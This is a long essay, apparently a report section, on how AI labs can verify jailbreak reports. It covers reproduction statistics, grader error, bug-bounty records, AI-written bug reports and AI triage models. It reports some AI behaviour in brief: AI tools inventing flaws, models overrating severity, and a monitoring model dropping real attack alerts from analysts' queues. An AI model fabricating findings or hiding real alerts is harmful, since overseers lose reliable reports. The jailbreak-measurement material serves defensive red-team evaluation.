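A success rate given in an outside report can be ambiguous. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticize an earlier study for comparing two jailbreak methods under different rules. One method counted as successful if any of 392 answers was harmful, while the other was judged on a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the first rule gives a success rate of about 98% and the second gives 1%.

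The same researchers sent 160 plain requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, at a high temperature, and their grader found at least one success for 83% of them. Many published jailbreaks had scored lower on that model. The 83% overstates the danger because some of the requests were ones no reasonable policy would forbid, but the result suggests that labs should also run the reporter's request without the supposed jailbreak, the same number of times, as a control. If the plain request succeeds equally often, the technique adds nothing, although the model may still have a problem.

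If all n attempts fail, the lab can still put an upper bound on the prompt's success rate. The bound is the rate at which n straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. When that rate is small, it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Sixty failures give an upper bound of about 5%, and 300 give about 1%. Ten failures give 30% by the rule and 26% by exact calculation, so the prompt could still work one time in four.

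A low success rate can still be dangerous. At 5%, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average, which a simple program can make in minutes. Angell and colleagues point out that if a million queries a day each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the model will produce about one a day. But if the lab suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests, a technique that usually fails is much less useful to an attacker. The lab needs to estimate how many attempts an attacker could make and how likely the technique is to work within that number.

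A lab may be able to estimate the share of requests for which a universal jailbreak would work at least once in many attempts, without making all those attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each request and measured how widely success rates differed among requests. From this they predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Their average error was less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

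### How far ten failures should lower confidence

The rule of three leaves out what the lab believed before it started. Suppose the lab thinks a claim is 20% likely to be real, and that a real one would reproduce 10% of the time. It then makes ten attempts, which all fail. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the claim is real is:

(0.2 × 0.9¹⁰) / (0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.8) ≈ 8%

The 0.8 in the denominator is the chance that the claim is false. If it is false and the grader makes no mistakes, all ten attempts are certain to fail. The probability that the claim is true falls to about 3% after 20 failures and about 1% after 30. Ten failures are stronger evidence against a claim of a higher success rate. If the reporter had claimed that the prompt worked half the time, ten failures would have cut the probability to about 0.02%.

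Whether 8% is low enough depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, the report about the bank email was worth a $100 check only if it was more than 20% likely to be real, so at 8% the lab can close it. The report about a chemical weapon was worth a $2,000 check at any probability above 0.02%. Starting from the same 20%, the lab would need 68 failed attempts in a row to get below that.

The lab seldom knows how often the behavior would appear if the claim were real. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that the claim is real and the behavior appears in 10% of attempts, a 10% chance that the claim is real and the behavior appears in 1% of attempts, and an 80% chance that the claim is false. After 59 failed attempts, the probability that the claim is real is still about 6.5%, almost all of it from the 1% case. More failures are mainly evidence that the behavior is rare if it exists. The lab then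 has to decide whether such a rare behavior would matter.

### A 50% requirement judged on ten attempts

A lab may want to pay only for behavior that reproduces reliably. OpenAI, for example, requires a reproduction rate of at least 50%. If a lab applies such a rule by making ten attempts and requiring five successes, many of its decisions will depend on chance.

| True reproduction rate | Chance of at least 5 successes in 10 | Chance of at least 50 successes in 100 |
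|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| 30% | 15% | Less than 0.1% |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |

Suppose a lab requires a reported behavior to occur at least half the time, and tests this by making ten attempts and looking for at least five successes. A behavior that occurs exactly half the time will fail this test 38% of the time, while one that occurs only 30% of the time will pass in about one case out of seven. A hundred attempts, with a threshold of fifty successes, reliably separate a 40% rate from a 60% rate, but a behavior at exactly 50% will still pass only about half the time.

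A lab could reduce this problem by rejecting a report only when the results clearly rule out the required rate. Two or fewer successes in ten attempts would be a reasonable cutoff, because a behavior with a true rate of 50% would produce so few successes only about 5% of the time. However, a behavior with a true rate of 30% would also avoid rejection 62% of the time. When results are borderline, the lab can make more attempts, which usually takes less effort than arguing with the reporter.

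Running more attempts doesn't help if the threshold measures the wrong thing. A behavior that occurs 10% of the time will almost never meet a 50% threshold, yet someone who tries 29 times has a 95% chance of producing it at least once. The threshold makes sense if the lab wants reports that its engineers can work with easily, but it is a poor measure of danger.

### When the grader is wrong

All these calculations assume that the lab grades every attempt correctly. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers. If the lab makes 200 attempts at a behavior that never occurs, it should expect about four false hits and has a 98% chance of at least one. A lab that kept trying until the first hit would confirm nearly every false claim. Even ten attempts have an 18% chance of producing at least one false hit.

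Missed successes matter too, because they increase the number of attempts needed. If the true success rate is 5% and the grader catches only 60% of harmful answers, the lab will see a rate of 3%. It then needs 99 attempts rather than 59 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Chouldechova and colleagues combine both errors in one formula:

measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers flagged × (1 − true rate))

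A lab that knows its grader's error rates can estimate how often the model really gives harmful answers. Suppose the grader catches 90% of harmful answers, wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and flags 13 of 200 answers, or 6.5%. The true rate is then about (6.5 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 5%. If the behavior never occurred, the lab should still expect about four false positives in 200 attempts.

A grader's error rate changes with the material. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each produce harmful answers half the time, and a grader that is 80% accurate on both. If the grader wrongly flags safe answers more often on one system and misses harmful answers more often on the other, it can measure the first at 60% and the second at 46%. An error rate that a lab measured on ordinary conversations may therefore be wrong for the strange outputs that jailbreaks often produce.

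Schwinn and colleagues tested four widely used AI graders on 6,642 human-labeled answers from four open models under several kinds of attack. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers, the graders did only slightly better than chance. The test was unusually hard because it included only answers that another AI grader had already flagged as harmful. The graders would have scored much better on a mixture that included plain refusals. But flagged answers are what a lab has to judge after a suspected hit, so the result is a strong reason not to confirm a report on one automated verdict.

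Adding more AI graders may not help. For some kinds of request, the graders in that study agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong according to the human labels. Collecting several flagged answers to the same request did help, because each additional answer raises the chance that at least one is actually harmful.

Other studies found graders more reliable, though with large differences between them. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers checked their AI grader on answers chosen for their difficulty. They agreed with 91% of its 80 verdicts about unsafe answers and 79% of its 104 verdicts about whether the model had refused a harmless request. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared two AI graders with people and found that Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT grader made fewer such errors but agreed with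 people less often overall.

The crudest way to score attempts, counting any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, was also the least accurate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) ran 50 requests 100 times each, and by this measure every request succeeded at least once. When the researchers read the answers, the share that succeeded at least once fell to about 42%, because some outputs were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

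AI graders can also give different verdicts on the same text. Larsen found that one Qwen model gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, and the grader labeled those answers inconsistently for nine of the requests. Monteuuis and colleagues collected ten verdicts from a grader and counted a jailbreak as successful only if all ten were "harmful." Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. With the grader's temperature at 0, they didn't fall at all, so the whole drop came from randomness in the grader. Parts of that evaluation used only ten prompts, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Setting a grader's temperature to 0 is a sensible precaution, but the grader can still make the same mistake every time.

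### Where attempts are not independent

The binomial calculations are valid only if the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Broadwater warns that shared state, temporary server conditions and rate limits can make attempts depend on one another, so the results look more certain than they are.

The easiest mistake is to repeat the prompt in the same conversation. A refusal stays in the model's context and may make another refusal more likely. Memory that carries over between conversations can have a similar effect. Repeated harmful requests may also cause a monitoring system to restrict the test account, and every later attempt then fails whether or not the report is correct. If the lab updates a classifier during testing, attempts made before and after the update test different versions of the product.

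Hidden differences between users can mislead testers even more. Suppose a prompt always works on the 10% of accounts with a certain setting and never works on the rest. If an employee makes 300 attempts from one account, there is a 90% chance that all of them fail, because every attempt depends on the same setting. The binomial formula, applied to 300 attempts at a 10% success rate, would put that chance at practically zero. Ten attempts from each of 30 accounts would miss the behavior only about 4% of the time.

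### A procedure for verification

The lab should first record and hold fixed the model version, the developer's instructions, the classifiers, the temperature, the tools and the account settings, then reproduce the reporter's conversation as exactly as it can. If the lab keeps logs and the reporter agrees, it may be able to confirm the output without new attempts by looking up the original conversation.

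Some serving software can now give identical answers to identical requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one such system. This helps a lab replay a particular successful attempt or find out whether a new classifier stops it. The lab can't measure a reproduction rate this way if it uses the same random seed each time, because 100 identical answers contain no more information than one.

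The lab should next sample in stages. Ten fresh conversations will almost always reveal a behavior that occurs at least 30% of the time. If none of them does, the lab can go on to 60 for a moderately serious claim and to 300 or more for a grave one. The attempts take little work, since a program can run them and most answers will be plain refusals that are quick to grade. The lab should spread the attempts over different accounts and times of day. It should test the reporter's exact wording before trying any rewordings, and count the rewordings separately.

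A lab is better placed than outsiders to measure very rare behavior because it can alter its own model. Angell and colleagues made versions of a model that were more likely to give harmful answers, sampled from those versions, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000. They tested the method on small models that answered single messages, so a lab would have to check that it works on a full product with long conversations.

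The grader should work blind, because a grader who knows that a famous researcher sent the report, or that the team hopes to close it, may judge a borderline answer differently. The lab can mix answers to the reported prompt with answers to the plain request and to harmless prompts, and hide which is which. The harmless prompts also let the lab estimate the grader's current false positive rate.

A person should then confirm every hit that could change the decision, and for technical subjects that person needs to be an expert. If two graders each had a 2% false positive rate and made unrelated mistakes, both would be wrong about a harmless answer only 0.04% of the time. Two AI graders often make the same mistakes, so labs can't rely on them to reach that rate.

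The lab should set a stopping rule before it sees any results. Otherwise an employee who doubts the report can stop after a run of failed attempts, and one who believes it can continue until an attempt succeeds. A sequential test sets the stopping rule in advance but still allows the lab to finish early. In an example from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), such a test needs about 58 trials on average to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 95%, compared with 184 under a conservative formula for a fixed number of trials.

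Suppose a lab wants to tell a 10% reproduction rate from a 1% rate, with about a 5% chance of error either way. It keeps a running score, adding 2.30 for each success and subtracting 0.095 for each failure. Each change is the natural logarithm of the result's probability at a 10% rate divided by its probability at a 1% rate. The lab confirms the claim if the score reaches 2.94 and stops if it falls to −2.94. Two successes within the first 19 attempts confirm the claim, and 31 straight failures end the test. For a grave claim, the lab might instead compare 1% with 0.1%, and would then need 326 straight failures to stop.

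With the Bayesian approach, the reason for stopping a test doesn't affect the final probability. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explains this advantage but warns that the results may be misleading if the model changes during the test. A lab using this approach should still write down in advance what probability is low enough to close the report, because it is easy to relax that threshold after a long run of refusals.

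The lab should record "not reproduced" separately from "false." The record of the bank-email test might read, "No successes in 60 attempts with this model and these classifiers on this date. The rate under these conditions is probably below 5%." "False" should mean that the lab has evidence against the claim, such as a log showing that the model never gave the answer in the screenshot. HackerOne's "not applicable" label would not distinguish between the two. Separate records also let the lab reopen an old report when a second person describes the same behavior. Two independent reports of a behavior that the lab couldn't reproduce in 60 attempts are much better evidence than either one alone.

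## Platform records: how many reports are valid and what changes the mix

The number of reports a lab must test this carefully depends on what people send it. Labs publish few figures, but software bug bounties have run long enough to leave useful records.

### Why invalid rates differ so much

Bugcrowd classed 34.5% of the reports it received between 2013 and 2015 as invalid. HackerOne's rate was higher at first, according to its 2015 review, *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs*, which sorts closed reports into three groups. A "clear" report describes a valid flaw that the company has fixed. A "nominal" report duplicates a clear one or describes something the company has decided not to fix. An "invalid" report is one that the company closed as "not applicable" or "spam," or a duplicate of such a report. To improve the mix, HackerOne introduced reputation scores and, three months later, capped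 how many reports low-scoring reporters could send.

| Stage | Clear | Nominal | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either change | 14% | 33% | 53% |
| With reputation scores | 20% | 41% | 39% |
| With scores and caps | 23% | 41% | 36% |

The scores and caps probably helped, but HackerOne had no comparison group. The platform was also growing fast, so its mix of companies and reporters may have changed for other reasons.

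In *Internal vs. Expert Triage*, on HackerOne's site, Stephens and Timpe now put the share of invalid submissions at 60% to 80%, compared with 36% in 2015. The difference may not reflect a steep decline in quality, because they don't define "invalid." If they mean every report that didn't lead to a fix, the 2015 figure was already 77%. The article also promotes HackerOne's triage service, and a high figure makes that service look more necessary.

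The share of invalid reports also depends on who may submit. In 2015, 47% of reports to HackerOne's public programs were invalid, compared with 15% in its invitation-only programs, which admit only reporters with high reputation scores. A platform's overall invalid rate can therefore rise because more of its customers open their programs to the public. The top tenth of reporters by reputation found 80% of the valid flaws, while the bottom half sent nearly 60% of the invalid reports. This is partly circular, because the reputation score is based on the validity of past reports.

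Many invalid reports may accurately describe real problems. Among the invalid reports that companies had disclosed on HackerOne by 2021, the most common reason for rejection was that the finding was out of scope, usually because the program had excluded that type of flaw. False positives came second. Better checking by reporters would therefore prevent only some invalid reports, and clearer rules might prevent more.

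### Duplicates and the danger of leaving a report open

Some valid reports describe a flaw the company already knows about. For *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues collected 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, and 6,066 on Firefox. About 15% of the Chromium reports and 21% of the Firefox reports were duplicates.

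A duplicate wastes some staff time, but it also shows that a second person could find the same flaw. Atefi and colleagues removed repeat reports by the same person and counted other duplicates as independent rediscoveries. In the releases ordinary people use, other reporters rediscovered 8.6% of Chromium flaws and 9.3% of Firefox flaws.

A rediscovery rate of about one in eleven is too high to support some researchers' earlier argument that companies gain little by fixing flaws before anyone exploits them. They reasoned that attackers may never find the flaws and that a fix shows attackers where to look, but this argument requires rediscovery to be very rare. Chromium took 81 days on average to fix these flaws, and Firefox took 74. A company that leaves 100 similar flaws open for as long should expect other honest reporters to find about nine of them.

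Nobody knows how many more flaws attackers will find, because attackers don't report them. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had exploited. The true numbers are probably higher, since victims may not notice an attack. Attackers would also have exploited some other flaws if the companies had fixed them more slowly.

Rediscoveries were most common in the first few days after a report and continued at a lower rate for a long time. Atefi and colleagues conclude that a limited pool of flaws is easy to find quickly, while others may stay hidden for years. A company therefore has good reason to look at a new report within days, but it can't assume that an old flaw has become safe. When a second report of the same flaw arrives, the team should also raise the priority of the first instead of simply closing the second as a duplicate. If two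 people independently find the same flaw in the same week, it is probably easy to find, and an attacker is more likely to have found it too.

### What happened when Google raised its rewards

A company can also try to improve the mix by paying more for the reports it values most. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bounty program from $31,337 to $101,010 but left rewards for its lowest-priority products unchanged. Wang and colleagues ran an event study, comparing outcomes before and after the change. Their data covered 957 distinct vulnerabilities that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024. For comparison, they used two other Google programs whose posted rewards stayed the same.

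Google received an average of 35.4 valid bugs a month before it raised rewards and 48.3 after, a 37% rise. Valid bugs in the comparison programs rose 11%, which could easily be chance. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Bugs in the most sensitive products, where rewards had risen most, went from about 1% of the total to about 7%.

The number of new reporters didn't rise, but experienced reporters found more high-value bugs than before, and Google attracted a small group of unusually productive newcomers. This suggests the money mainly influenced people who treat bug hunting as serious work. Someone who stumbles on a flaw while using a product may report it whatever the reward.

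The evidence that the rewards caused the overall increase is weaker than the 37% suggests. When Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July 2024, they estimated 10 extra bugs a month, with a margin of error from 8 fewer to 28 more. The same test gave a clearer result for the most sensitive products. Google opened a separate bounty for its Cloud products in October 2024, and the overall increase disappears when Cloud bugs are excluded, though the increase in high-value bugs remains. The comparison programs are an imperfect control because their average payment per bug rose by 76% even though their posted rewards didn't change.

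For triage, the study's biggest limitation is that it counts only bugs that Google accepted, and most reports to Google don't lead to an accepted bug. The higher rewards could have attracted thousands of invalid reports without changing these figures, so the study can't test the theoretical prediction that a higher bounty increases valid and invalid reports in the same proportion. It does suggest that a lab should concentrate any increase in rewards on the findings it most wants, such as universal jailbreaks, instead of raising every reward.

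### AI-written reports at curl

The study stopped at the end of 2024 partly because AI tools changed bug hunting in 2025. The best public record of that change comes from curl, a free data-transfer tool with billions of installations, whose creator, Daniel Stenberg, often writes about the reports the project receives. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, September 2025) describes a team of seven that received three or four reports a week, usually sent a first reply within an hour and quickly dismissed most of them.

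By then, some reporters were sending flaws that an AI had made up. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) gives an example in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session were all invented. LWN describes several remedies that Stenberg tried. A form that asked reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Public shaming helped, but not enough, and banned reporters could open new accounts the next day.

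The curl project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, almost seven years after it launched its bounty, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). Its official notice said that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to find and make up problems, as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

The project also left HackerOne, but returned in March without a bounty. By April, made-up reports were no longer a problem, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them described confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. More of the remaining reports than before described real bugs with no effect on security.

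Better AI tools probably explain much of the change. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend, and the end of curl's bounty can't explain the improvement across all those projects. Ending the bounty may also have discouraged people from inventing flaws.

The better reports were harder to deal with, because an accurate report can take hours or days to assess, while a team can dismiss a made-up flaw once it sees that the code doesn't exist. In October 2026, curl received about 10 reports a day for several days, roughly 20 times the rate of a year earlier, according to Stenberg's weekly note. Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that people had sent hundreds of reports in recent months, all involving AI. Most were accurate, and many came with a working demonstration, but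 they were far too long and often described an ordinary bug as a vulnerability.

The clearest measurement comes from November 2026, when Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
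| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports identified something that needed fixing. That makes 9% of them invalid if a valid report is one that leads to any fix, or 89% if it has to identify a vulnerability. The 11% that counted as vulnerabilities isn't strictly comparable with the 15% to 16% from spring, because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Still, the results are good evidence that AI tools have become much better at finding defects than at judging whether they matter.

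Judging defects also costs more than finding them. Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security, a software security company, in which an AI scan of one large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would cost $128,000.

Since October 26, 2026, curl has handled reports of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them and write fixes. Only high and critical reports stay private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. He thinks a serious flaw is unlikely to be published by mistake because reporters almost never understate a problem. Over the past few years, the team could quickly tell that more than 90% of submissions were below high severity.

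### How other programs responded

Bugcrowd's three-week surge came in March 2026, while curl's reports were improving. Most of the submissions were false positives or low-quality AI findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for similar reasons.

In March, Google's open-source bounty program began to require stronger proof for some reports, such as a reproduction in an automated testing system (CSO Online, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, 2026). In October, Google stopped accepting most new reports to that program until 2027. Google said the "vast majority" of a rising number of automated submissions were not valid (Poireault, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). It made an exception for supply-chain reports and directed other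 reporters to its remaining programs.

At least two things could explain why this differs from curl's experience. Google was still offering up to $31,337 for a report, which may have attracted people who didn't check what their tools produced. Google may also count real but harmless bugs as invalid, in which case it would have rejected most of the OSS-Scanner findings too. We can't tell from the published figures which matters more.

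Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports* is guidance for Chrome's security staff on handling AI-written reports quickly. It lists signs that an AI wrote a report, including functions that don't exist, irrelevant references, heavy use of emojis and dozens of submissions a day from one person. Triagers can give reports with these signs lower priority. They should skip the prose, check the references, and read any demonstration before running it. If a report has neither a simple demonstration that looks workable nor a believable crash record, they can close it without detailed analysis.

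The guidance warns that AI use doesn't make a report invalid. This warning has become more important, since curl's recent reports all involved AI and signs of AI writing would not help sort them. Requiring a demonstration is a more lasting test because it concerns the flaw itself, though AI tools can now easily write demonstrations too.

Some programs changed their rules because they received too many valid reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, which uses donations to reward people who find flaws in open-source software, paused its payouts. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne's explanation that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted. Node.js, a JavaScript platform, lost its bounty funding as a result but still accepts and triages reports, according to Node.js' *discontinuing security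 bug bounties*. Better triage alone wouldn't have solved this, because someone still has to fix each confirmed flaw.

Apple limited how many open reports each researcher can have. The startup Bynario says this cap initially stopped it from reporting a macOS flaw, according to eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*. Apple later contacted the company, investigated, and credited Bynario's founder and two other researchers in a security advisory. A cap blocks reports over the limit before anyone reads them, so a lab that uses one should let people exceed it when they have evidence of serious harm.

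### What carries over to jailbreak reports

Labs should probably expect the same change in report quality that curl's maintainers saw. A reporter can use an AI to try thousands of prompts on a model and send in every answer that looks bad. Many of these reports will be accurate but unimportant, like the bank email. Requiring proof will reduce their number less than it did for software, because the proof is often just the prompt and the model's answer, which the reporter already has. A lab can learn more by asking reporters what the answer would let someone do that they couldn't otherwise, although reporters will often get this wrong, as they do with software.

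The browser rediscovery rates don't apply directly to jailbreaks. They depend on reviewers judging whether two reports describe the same flaw, which is much harder with prompts. They are also probably too low for anything that AI tools can search for, because the data end in 2022 and, as Stenberg points out, several people now run the same tools. People can also spread a jailbreak by copying the prompt, without rediscovering it. But independent reports of the same behavior suggest that it is easy to find, so a lab should count them even if it pays only for the first.

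Handling minor reports in public is riskier for labs than for curl. Once curl releases a fix, users can install it and remove the flaw. A lab may have no complete fix for a jailbreak it publishes, and a technique that seems minor on one request may also work on more harmful ones. The lab could instead publish the type of behavior and its test results without the prompt, which would still help other reporters avoid sending duplicates.

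Public records can also lead a lab to plan its staffing around far too many serious reports. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2025) covers 4,033 disclosed reports, of which 43% were of high or critical severity. At curl, where Stenberg describes all submissions, the share was below 10%. The projects and severity scales differ, but selection probably explains part of the gap, because reports that nobody has reviewed generally stay private.

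Wrongly rejected reports are even harder to see. The browser study includes only valid reports, the Google study includes only accepted bugs, and HackerOne treats each company's decision as correct when calculating its percentages. Bynario's case became public because Bynario spoke about it, but other reporters may give up without going public.

A lab can estimate how many valid reports it wrongly closes by having a second team recheck a random sample of closed reports. Suppose it closes 5,000 reports in a year, rechecks 200, and finds that four describe real and important problems. The best estimate is that it wrongly closed about 100 reports, though the true number could be from about 30 to 250. If the lab rechecks only the closures that reporters appeal, it will miss wrongly closed reports that nobody appealed.

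## Tests of reviewers: how well people and AI models sort reports

Rechecking closed reports takes time from busy, skilled staff, so companies have begun to use AI models for the first round of sorting. Zheng and colleagues tested how well models sort 9,942 reports that companies had disclosed on HackerOne. The companies had accepted 8,542 as valid and rejected 1,400. A model read each report and answered only "valid" or "invalid," and its answer counted as correct if it matched the company's decision. The instructions defined "informative" reports as invalid, so a true but unimportant finding like the bank email would count as invalid.

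The researchers randomly set aside a fifth of the reports (1,989) for testing, keeping the share of invalid reports the same in the test set and the remaining 7,953. They trained RoBERTa, a smaller and older language model, on the remaining reports before testing it. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek instructions but no examples.

| Model | Accuracy | Valid reports accepted | Invalid reports caught | Rejections that were correct |
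|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 91% | 28% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 79% | 85% | 44% | 32% |
| RoBERTa | 88% | 96% | 43% | 61% |

### Why 82% accuracy is a poor result

GPT-5's rates correspond to roughly these numbers of test reports:

| | GPT-5 accepted | GPT-5 rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1,559 | 150 | 1,709 |
| Invalid | 203 | 77 | 280 |

A program that accepted every report would have been right about the 1,709 valid ones and wrong about the rest, for an accuracy of 86%. GPT-5 and DeepSeek were both less accurate. GPT-5 also failed to reject most of the invalid reports, and two-thirds of the reports it did reject were valid.

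Few labs will have a queue in which 86% of reports are valid. Stephens and Timpe put the share of invalid reports on HackerOne at 60% to 80%. Suppose a lab receives 1,000 reports, 200 of them valid, and the models make errors at the same rates as in the test.

| Model | Accuracy | Invalid reports passed on, out of 800 | Valid reports closed, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40% | 580 | 18 |
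| DeepSeek | 52% | 449 | 31 |
| RoBERTa | 53% | 460 | 9 |

GPT-5's accuracy falls by half, even though it recognizes each kind of report exactly as well as before. Staff would still have to read 762 of the 1,000 reports, and fewer than a quarter of those would be valid. But its rejections become much more reliable, with only 7% now mistaken. A lab considering such a tool should therefore ask for both error rates and apply them to its own mix of reports.

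The error rates might also differ in a real queue. Companies choose which reports to disclose, and the invalid ones they publish may be harder to recognize than ordinary spam. The reports were already public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

### Giving the model the reviewers' knowledge

Many of the models' mistakes involved reports that looked plausible but were out of scope, or reports whose evidence was in a screenshot or video. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5 some of the knowledge that human reviewers have. They tried this only on reports of information disclosure, the most common type of flaw in their data.

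One addition was the company's scope list, which names the websites and products its program covers. The other was a set of past reports that the researchers had labeled with reasons for rejection, such as "intended behavior" or "low impact." For each new report, the system looked up up to three very similar past reports and showed GPT-5 their text and, for invalid ones, the reason for rejection.

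| Information given to GPT-5 | Accuracy | Valid reports accepted | Invalid reports caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 78% | 87% | 29% |
| Report and scope list | 70% | 77% | 33% |
| Report and similar past reports | 89% | 89% | 86% |
| All three | 80% | 79% | 86% |

The scope lists made GPT-5 less accurate, perhaps because a list of web addresses does little to show whether a finding matters. The past reports helped a lot. With them, staff would have 293 reports left to read in the queue of 1,000, and 61% of those would be valid. The system would wrongly close 22 valid reports.

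Part of this gain may come from looking up how a nearly identical report was handled, since the researchers set the similarity threshold high enough to find reports of essentially the same issue. That is useful for a lab that keeps receiving the same complaint, but it won't help with a kind of behavior that nobody has reported before. If staff have been wrongly closing one kind of report, the system will probably keep closing them too.

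### Whether reputation is evidence or bias

Human reviewers also know who sent a report. To see whether this affects their decisions, Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. In 60% of the pairs, the reporter with the higher reputation score got the better outcome. In 25%, the reporter with the lower score did, and in the remaining 15% the scores were equal. The researchers conclude that reputation may influence reviewers.

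The pairs are weak evidence of bias, partly because a better outcome itself raises a reporter's score and the researchers counted missing scores as zero. Similar reports can also deserve different outcomes if they concern different companies. In one pair, two people reported that an attacker could trick users into clicking hidden buttons on a website. Palo Alto Software fixed the problem for a reporter with a score of 8,342. Kubernetes, an open-source project, marked the other report, from someone with a score of 44, as "informative" because the clicks couldn't change anything sensitive, and that decision may be correct.

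A second test used RoBERTa as a neutral comparison. Among the reports it rejected, companies had accepted 59% of those from high-reputation reporters and 31% of those from low-reputation ones. This gap doesn't show whether reviewers are biased or experienced reporters submit better reports. The published rates imply that the companies judged about 93% of the first group's reports valid, compared with 79% of the second group's. If those shares reflect real quality, and RoBERTa rejects 5% of valid reports and 40% of invalid ones in both groups, valid reports would make up 62% of its rejections in the first group and 32% in the second, even if the companies never looked at reporters' names.

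A reporter's reputation is reasonable evidence before anyone has tested a claim. If 60% of an experienced reporter's claims hold up and 20% of newcomers' do, the lab can look at the experienced reporter's claim sooner. Test results should then quickly outweigh reputation. If a real problem would reproduce in 10% of attempts, ten failed attempts lower the probability that the claim is real from 60% to 34% for the experienced reporter and from 20% to 8% for a newcomer. After 60 failures, both probabilities are below 1%. But repeated attempts can't settle whether an answer is dangerous, so blind grading matters most when a lab judges severity.

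Newcomers lose the most if reviewers can see reporters' names. Those with a low score may face both more skeptical reviewers and HackerOne's cap on reports, which leaves them fewer chances to recover from an early rejection. Many people who report jailbreaks will be newcomers, including specialists who know far more about the subject of a dangerous answer than a prolific bug hunter does. When a lab rechecks its closed reports, it should compare the error rates for newcomers and established reporters.

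### What newer tests add

GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current models would probably do better at Zheng and colleagues' task. Newer studies of related tasks suggest that some of the problems will persist.

In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) asked eight models, all older than GPT-5, to rate the severity of 240 software reports. With the best instructions, the models chose the right level for 50% of reports, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 39%. They overrated at least 45% of reports under every set of instructions. When the instructions included an example, no model recognized more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. The models tended to treat what a reporter said "could" happen as demonstrated, and to assume the worst where information was missing.

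A much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, made the first of these mistakes too. One report showed that a user could change an account's email address without entering a password. Claude inferred that an attacker could then take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and rated the flaw 6.1 out of 10. When Feng and colleagues gave it a version of the report that separated the observed effect from the claimed consequences, it rated the flaw 4.2. Labs could easily do the same by giving reporters one field for what the model wrote and another for what they think that output would let someone do.

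People disagreed about that flaw even more. Its published ratings were 8.1 on Huntr, a bounty platform, and 3.5 in the US government's vulnerability database. The two sources' ratings differed for three of the four reports the researchers compared. Some of a model's "errors" are therefore ratings that another expert would have agreed with.

A lab can't assume that its own model will err in the safer direction, by taking reports too seriously. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model filtered alerts from a security monitoring system. It closed about 90% of the false alarms, but also between a third and a half of the alerts that showed a real attack. Of 39 attacks that the system had detected, 12 to 17 disappeared entirely from the analysts' queue.

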